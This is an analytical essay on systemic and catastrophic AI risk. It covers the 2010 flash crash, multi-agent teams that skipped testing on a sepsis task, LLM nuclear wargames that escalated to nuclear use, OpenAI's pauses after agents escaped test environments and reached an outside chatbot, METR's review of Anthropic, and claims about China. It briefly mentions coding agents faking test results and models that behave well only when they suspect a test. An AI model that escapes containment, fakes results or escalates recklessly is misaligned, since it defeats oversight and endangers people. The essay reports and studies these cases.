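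It isn't clear that the doctors lost a skill, either. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget how to recognize a polyp. Scientific American reports that Budzyń and colleagues think continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". If so, regular sessions without the tool may be enough to fix the problem. It would be much harder to fix for doctors who train with AI from the start and never acquire the skill, which this study can't measure. Hospitals can at least call in retired specialists, but there would be no such backup for the power grid in an enfeebled society where nobody can run it by hand.

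### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Tight coupling and emergent behavior are easiest to see in the 2010 stock-market crash that lasted less than half an hour. The trading programs involved mostly followed fixed rules and contained little that people would now call AI. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The table is based on the joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September.

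| New York time | Events |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 p.m. | Worries about Greek debt have made markets nervous. Orders to buy the E-Mini have shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual-fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
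| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, take many of the contracts. They end up holding about 3,300 more than they have sold. |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk. The price falls by about 3 percent, and other firms carry the fall into the stock market by selling shares. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7 percent. Orders to buy are down to about $58 million. |
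| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | In individual shares, many trading programs have paused because of the strange prices. Some sales go through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. |
| About 2:51 | The mutual-fund company's program finishes, having sold more than half of its contracts after the price began to recover. |
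| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading near sensible prices again. Exchanges later cancel more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. |

The 9 percent rule was meant to keep the sale from overwhelming the market, since heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when computers pass the same contracts back and forth. If normal trading is 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900. If other computers triple the volume by trading among themselves, it sells 2,700, even though no new investors want to buy. Those extra contracts give the other computers more to pass around, which raises the volume again.

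The crash was emergent behavior, because it came from the interaction of several programs and not from any one of them. The seller was using a common method for large orders, the high-frequency traders were limiting their risk, and the programs that paused were following a sensible safety rule. The programs were so tightly coupled that the worst fall took 15 seconds, too little time for a person to work out what was happening, but a five-second pause was enough to stop the chain reaction.

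The cause is still partly in dispute. The exchange denied that the large sale had caused the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. The following year, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to faking orders. If the prosecutors were right about his role, the crash combined misuse with an accident, because a few fake orders could do so much damage only in a market that was already fragile.

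### Teams of AI agents

Companies now also give work to teams of AI agents, which can fail together in less mechanical ways. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager that split the job into eight parts.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety target. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be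 (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its behavior on a different task.

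Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and less likely to fix the harm they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

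That percentage is weak evidence because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them at random. Something else about a team might have caused both the lack of testing and the poor result. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the other task but doubtful for the news task. All the models also came from one company.

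The attempted fixes for the teams are more informative because the researchers did assign those at random. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 31.8 points, to slightly above the level of single agents.

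Each agent in the team had the same alignment training as the agent that worked alone. Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also be dangerous. The team still produced a system that missed many more sick patients, so a company that tests only single agents could miss the problem.

### Release and proliferation

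A fault also does more harm when many organizations depend on the same software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. No AI model caused the failure, but a widely used one could fail in a similar way if an update changed its behavior in thousands of companies at once.

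How a developer releases a model affects this risk. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, both bad updates and corrections can reach all of them at once. People who download the model can avoid a bad update by keeping an old version that works, but the developer can't make them install a correction, and some will remove the model's safeguards. Outside researchers can also examine a downloadable model for faults that the developer missed. Neither kind of release is safer in every respect, so a hospital or power company needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model.

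### Nuclear command and control

All of these problems can occur together in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that it fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimistic one. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida, and officers learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a real satellite came over the horizon.

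Leveson credits the absence of an accidental nuclear war mostly to very conservative engineering. To prevent accidental detonation, for example, designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation kept stray electricity away from the parts that set off a weapon, incompatibility meant those parts responded only to a signal unlikely to occur by chance, and inoperability meant a fire would disable the weapon before it destroyed the safety devices. Engineers can analyze such simple devices completely, but they can't test complex software in every situation. Leveson sees no way to make AI trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future, so she would ban it from nuclear command and control.

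One of her examples shows how helpful software can undermine a careful plan. A Navy pilot on a test aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. This might have been useful in combat, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew that the software could do it.

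The ban is convincing for the machinery that launches or detonates a weapon, where a small gain in speed or convenience can't justify an unknown risk. It is harder to apply to the information that leaders receive. An AI system that summarizes intelligence or estimates an enemy's intentions may persuade a president that an attack is coming, even if it is entirely separate from the launch system. Human judgment was the last safeguard in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. An officer who had spent years approving a machine's correct assessments might find it harder to reject a false one.

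In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) explored how AI models reason in a crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

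To represent mistakes and technical failures, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one. Each such action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident. At 10 percent per action, the chance of at least one accident in 15 actions is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action before the game replaced it.

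The exercise can't show how likely a real nuclear war is. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation. No humans played the same game for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He also notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The exercise didn't test the more realistic question of how a human leader would act on a model's advice.

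It did find a large change in behavior that would also matter for an adviser. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six, but under a deadline it used them in every game. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, officials who had tried the model only in the slower games would have come to trust it as a cautious adviser. A real missile warning sets a deadline of about half an hour, the time an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

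## The conditions under which AI is developed

The primer's fourth dimension covers the conditions under which AI is developed: competition, weak safety cultures, too little safety research, a society's resilience and a profession's memory. These conditions don't cause harm directly, but they belong in the scheme because they make failures under the other three dimensions more or less likely. A tight deadline, for example, affects how carefully people build and test the software that reads a radar screen.

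Several modest influences can combine to have a large effect. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault, the developer's reviewers miss 10 percent of such faults, and the customer's operators miss half of those. The chance of damage from such a fault is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent. If the developer is hurrying to beat a rival and the three figures rise to 30, 30 and 60 percent, the chance of damage becomes 5.4 percent, more than five times as high, although no single figure more than tripled. An investigator would find a bad model, a missed test and an inattentive operator, but might not mention the competition that made all three more likely.

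### Competitive pressure

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Both then choose simultaneously whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. Deploying a version at the limit of its knowledge improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

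The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the "enmity" between the two states, a number between 0 and 1. A disaster gives each of them −1, so both would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows why it might gamble anyway. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it rushes, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. If winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, then waiting is worth −e and rushing is worth −d − (1 − d − w) × e. Rushing is therefore better when e × (d + w) is greater than d. In the table, d is 10 percent throughout.

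| Laggard | Chance of winning by rushing | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of rushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind a mild rival | 30% | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.22 | Waits |
| Close behind a bitter rival | 30% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.46 | Rushes |
| Far behind a bitter rival | 2% | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.63 | Waits |

In the full model the laggard might catch up while it waits, which makes waiting more attractive than it is here, but the pattern is the same. The laggard skips safety work when it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' settings, catching up reduces the risk of disaster per attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. A close race between bitter rivals can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader.

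Their model also gives a reason to be careful with safety research. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, both can hold back. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the whole race more dangerous, because the states would be tempted to deploy the versions they had been holding back. Reducing enmity never has this drawback in the model.

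Competition can also reward safety, because a firm loses money when it has an accident. Boeing hurried to update its 737 when Airbus brought out a more efficient rival, and two crashes of the updated plane, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion and many orders, far more than extra months of safety work would have cost.

Stafford and colleagues also considered a race in which a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. Under similar conditions, the laggard still cut corners because wanting to win was reason enough. But their race has one prize, whereas a software company has to keep its customers year after year, so its reputation should matter more. The reply is therefore fairly strong for routine failures, like a coding agent that deletes files. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1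 trillion, even if it does $10 trillion of damage.

An accident at one company can also hurt the others. CNAS warned that AI incidents could cause a public backlash that hampers the technology's development. American nuclear operators faced this problem after Three Mile Island and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

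Developers' own safety rules reflect pressure from rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Such changes can be defended, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

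### Safety culture and the Challenger accident

The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected that hot gas would never reach the rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings. The shuttle returned safely, and engineers decided that a little erosion was acceptable, partly because each joint had a second ring. Worse damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept.

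On the night before Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. A booster joint leaked the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People see a departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so the process is hard to notice from inside.

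Better use of the evidence might have helped. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and among those flights the damage showed no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The 24 safe missions before Challenger were also less reassuring than they looked. If every launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance (0.96^24) of completing all 24 safely.

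### The pauses at OpenAI

An AI developer could gradually become lax in the same way if it treated each harmless escape from a test environment as proof that escapes are tolerable. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a useful test of whether this happens.

OpenAI had voluntarily promised to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July, after an escape from a test environment, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed that level. OpenAI calls the escape the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, partly after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, and slowed the model's development.

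OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and strengthened the barriers around its research systems, at "great cost and delays" to its research. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

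The pause covered particular training runs, and other research continued. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August.

On September 20 another agent got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

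These pauses are good evidence against normalization. NASA launched nine shuttles in 1985 while its engineers kept finding damaged seals, whereas OpenAI stopped twice. The pauses are weaker evidence of foresight, because both followed incidents, and the September escape came a month after OpenAI had announced tighter security. Stopping may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it was no longer accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

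Future decisions depend heavily on a few people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. Like the engineers who worried about Challenger, the senior staff can advise but not veto. OpenAI has since begun admitting outside assessors, who are less likely than staff to have grown used to the company's exceptions. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations and sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

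### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic also found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking evaluations, or about one in 47,000 runs, according to 北京商报. The two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. At that rate, a developer that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several escapes. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that wasn't essential.

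In August, Anthropic held that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better sign of a healthy culture than a delay after an accident would be.

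METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined how candidly Anthropic reports on its own acceleration. It found that the company's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it criticized the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

The August report went further, but its public and private versions differed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording may have been literally accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

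METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

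METR published a broader assessment on the same day as its review, and Lorica (2026) summarizes the method in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the effects of the different causes are additive, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the previous one.

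The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. If the central figure is right, though, models improve as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months. Review teams would have to work faster or hold models back for longer.

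METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, other researchers can't check most of the report's reasoning. The redactions are sensible, since the missing details might intensify the race, but they mean that competition also limits outside scrutiny, one of the better protections against a weak safety culture. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and letting it disclose that the redactions mattered.

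### Spending on safety research

Nobody publishes a complete account of global spending on AI safety research, so the best estimates count people or papers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed the organizations in the field and added up his estimates of the staff at each. He counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy and other nontechnical work. The total depends on guesses about how many people at large companies do safety research, and it is now more than a year old.

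The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at CSET, used software to identify AI safety papers in a large database of research articles. Safety papers made up about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. This method misses research that companies don't publish, and it can't distinguish major advances from minor ones.

Such counts depend heavily on definitions. The 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned equal a quarter of McAleese's worldwide technical total, but many of them presumably secure systems and fix faults. That work is valuable but may not count as research. Similarly, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI is paying for detection, which doesn't necessarily help anyone learn how to build a model that behaves better.

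AI companies' pledges are also an unreliable guide to how much they will devote to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that research on controlling superintelligent systems would receive a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team responsible for this work within a year, and former employees said the team had never received that share.

Developers are likely to underinvest in safety research even if they are all sensible. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of ten developers $30 million in expected losses. Together they would save $300 million, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. They could share the cost, or a government could pay.

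Companies have good reasons to fund some of this work themselves. Customers dislike a coding agent that fakes its test results, so fixing that problem improves the product. But customers can't tell when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, so companies have much less commercial incentive to work on that problem. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Nobody knows how much research would be enough, so the figure is a proposal about priorities.

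### Social resilience

Even a well-prepared government needs people to believe its warnings. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection and death rates across 177 countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022). Official scores for pandemic preparedness didn't predict which countries did well, but countries with higher trust, in government and among citizens, had fewer infections. They estimated that the world would have had 13 percent fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40 percent fewer if they had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do. These are correlations, and high-trust countries differ from others in many ways.

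A small change in cooperation can determine whether an outbreak grows. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, and people who follow health advice infect half as many. If 80 percent follow it, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.9, and 1,000 new cases shrink to about 350 after ten rounds of infection. If only 50 percent follow it, the average is 1.125, and 1,000 new cases grow to about 3,200. An AI-generated flood of false advice could cause that difference by persuading only three people in ten to stop following health advice.

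The same applies to crises other than disease outbreaks. After a cyberattack on a bank, convincing fake reports that other banks have failed could start a run on healthy ones. A public that can't agree on basic facts will be slower to act together.

But agreement is only useful if people agree on something true. Officials are sometimes wrong early in a crisis, and a public that believed them without question would repeat their mistakes. Independent laboratories and local reporters help because they can correct a government as well as confirm what it says.

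### Engineering memory

In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had occurred roughly thirty years apart. They suggested that one generation of engineers wasn't passing on its hard-won caution to the next.

| Year | Bridge | What the designers underestimated | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | The weakness of long cast-iron girders | – |
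| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | The force of the wind | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Buckling under the bridge's own weight | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Wind setting a light, narrow deck in motion | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Buckling of thin steel plates during construction | 30 |

The engineer Henry Petroski developed the idea in *Design Paradigms* (1994). The designers of a new kind of bridge are cautious because they know how little they know. Their bridges stand, so later designers build longer, lighter and cheaper ones, until an effect that was once negligible brings one down. The main span of the Golden Gate Bridge is about 47 times as long as the deck is wide. The ratio was 72 for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed four months after it opened.

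Petroski expected another major failure around 2000, perhaps of a cable-stayed bridge. London's Millennium Footbridge opened in June 2000 and closed after two days because it swayed under pedestrians. It was not cable-stayed, and it injured nobody. Anyone who counts it as confirming the prediction would probably have accepted many other events too.

The thirty-year interval is doubtful for a similar reason. The table leaves out other deadly collapses, including the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio in 1876 and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia in 1967. Someone with a long enough list of failures can pick out a regular series. Petroski's account of how success leads to overconfidence is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the dates.

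Modern deep learning took off around 2011, so the field is only about halfway through its first thirty-year cycle. Most of its pioneers are still working, and it has had no disaster like the Tay Bridge collapse whose lessons could be forgotten, so retirement can't explain much about AI safety yet. But companies can lose knowledge faster than professions do, because experienced people resign, move to rivals or start new firms. Redactions like Anthropic's also keep some lessons from the rest of the field.

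AI developers could stretch successful designs much sooner than bridge engineers did. Bridge engineers took decades to go from sturdy decks to slender ones, while AI developers release several models a year and give each more freedom to act. A test environment that safely contained one model may not contain its successor. Engineers who remember every earlier incident might still misjudge the new model.

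AI developers can draw on some of the experience of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexities that earlier models didn't have. Bridge designers faced the same difficulty whenever they moved to a new kind of bridge.

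## The claim that an AI catastrophe is most likely to start in China

In the CNAS primer, Drexel and Withers write of an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China, and call this perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risks they studied. Their reasons are that the Chinese Communist Party is trying to accelerate AI development, has a record of mismanaging crises, and censors information about accidents.

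"Catalyzing Crisis" doesn't quantify "outsized". The word could mean that China is a likelier source of catastrophe than any other country, or only that it is likelier than its share of the world's AI work would suggest. Drexel's earlier writing points to the first meaning.

### From Chernobyl to "Promethean Rivalry"

In April 2022, a CNAS commentary urged the United States and China to reduce the threat of AI accidents. Thirteen months later, Drexel and his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley argued in the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that the danger of such accidents "is most severe in China".

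Drexel and Kelley's main comparison is with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War began at a power station with a flawed reactor, and a secretive government made it worse, while most people feared the arms race. Drexel and Kelley worry that people who watch today's rivalry for signs of war could overlook an AI accident in the same way.

| Case | What happened, according to Drexel and Kelley | Premise it supports |
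|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1959–1961 | Forced collectivization and a rush to make steel led to famine. Officials hid the early signs, and about 30 million people starved. | Acceleration, mismanagement |
| Blood trade, 1990s | At least a million people contracted HIV while local officials suppressed reports for years. Many of the officials won promotion. | Mismanagement, censorship |
| Satellite launch, 1996 | A rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. | Acceleration |
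| SARS, 2002 | The government covered up the outbreak for about four months. The virus killed 774 people worldwide. | Mismanagement, censorship |
| Wenzhou train collision, 2011 | Officials promised reform and buried the wreckage. | Censorship |
| COVID-19, 2019–2020 | Seven million people had left Wuhan before the government acknowledged that the virus spread between humans. | Mismanagement, censorship |

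Drexel and Kelley explain that officials hide bad news to protect their careers, so the government learns of problems late. Censorship produces "disaster amnesia", in which the public forgets what went wrong and companies face little pressure to improve. They connect this to a 2022 Ipsos survey, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, and that the concern was the loose safety culture and censorship behind it.

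In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel considered three ways the United States and China shape catastrophic risk: diplomatic agreements, industry forums and domestic safety cultures. He judged China's "deficient safety culture" to be probably the greatest danger, despite the Chinese government's regulations. He and Kelley had made a similar diagnosis in 2023, but at that time they wanted Americans to strengthen their own safety work, because the United States also faced "a high risk of costly failures". In 2025, he advised Washington to extend its lead over China as far as possible and to focus less on risks when promoting American AI abroad.

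### Two claims in one

A catastrophe usually takes a serious accident and then a failure to contain it. The phrase "most severe in China" covers both steps, but the three premises don't support both equally. Acceleration makes accidents more likely, because hurried engineers test less. Mismanagement makes an accident worse. Censorship does both, because it keeps other engineers from learning what went wrong and delays the response.

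The expected number of catastrophes is the number of serious accidents multiplied by the share that get out of hand. With invented figures for a single decade:

| Country | Serious accidents | Share that become catastrophes | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| China, with half as many accidents | 5 | 15% | 0.75 |
| China, with a fifth as many | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |

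In this example, an accident in China is three times as likely to become a catastrophe, so China is the likelier source as long as it has more than a third as many accidents as the United States. Someone who thinks it has fewer than that could accept everything Drexel and Kelley write about cover-ups and still expect the first catastrophe to start in the United States. The primer's definition of a catastrophe also tilts the comparison slightly toward China, because it includes mismanagement.

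A government's habits matter more when an accident unfolds slowly. The SARS cover-up lasted months, and an AI-assisted outbreak would give officials about as much time to hide the first cases, so the mismanagement premise is strong for biology. It is weak for automated trading, because the 2010 flash crash happened too fast for any government, honest or not, to have made much difference.

"Originating" is also ambiguous when applied to software. If a utility in Texas downloads a Chinese model and the model shuts down the local grid, the developer is Chinese but the emergency managers are American, and Beijing's handling of SARS has little bearing on the response. Drexel and Kelley raise the opposite case, in which a Chinese group steals or copies an American model and removes its safeguards.

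### How much the history proves

Drexel and Kelley chose their cases because the outcomes were bad, and they don't compare them with similar cases from democracies, which would be easy to find. The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States and did enormous damage worldwide. The 1984 Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in democratic India, at a plant that an American company controlled. A proper test would take all the serious accidents of one kind in several countries and count how many got worse because officials concealed them.

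Some of the cases also have little in common with AI. The Great Leap Forward was a campaign by a dictator whom few people dared to contradict, and it involved almost no experimental technology. Drexel and Kelley also cite the gene-edited babies of 2018. The scientist who created them did the work in secret and went to prison for it, although Drexel and Kelley say he initially won praise in China.

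The two coronavirus outbreaks are much better evidence. After SARS, China spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, yet Drexel and Kelley describe officials in Wuhan behaving in much the same way when COVID-19 emerged. A failure that recurs after an expensive reform probably has deep causes. But a government that conceals an outbreak may still be able to control it. China kept infections very low until late 2022 by severely restricting people's freedom, while more than a million Americans died. Similarly, the Chinese government might delay admitting an AI accident but still quickly order every company to switch the model off.

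So the claim that China would handle the first days of an accident worse has reasonable support, but the history provides much less evidence about where AI accidents will begin.

### China's emergency plan and safety rules

On February 25, 2025, China published a national emergency plan to replace its 2005 plan, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as things to monitor and prevent. Three days later, the Politburo discussed AI risks as a matter of public security, along with disaster prevention and food safety, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*.

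The plan's text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents. The accident category lists cybersecurity, data security and information security, but not AI. Officials facing a runaway AI model would presumably have to treat it under one of those three headings.

China also has many rules for AI developers. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing company Concordia AI, describes these testing requirements for consumer products as stronger than any in the United States, but roughly equal to what leading American companies already do voluntarily. A safety framework from a Chinese standards committee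 covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments.

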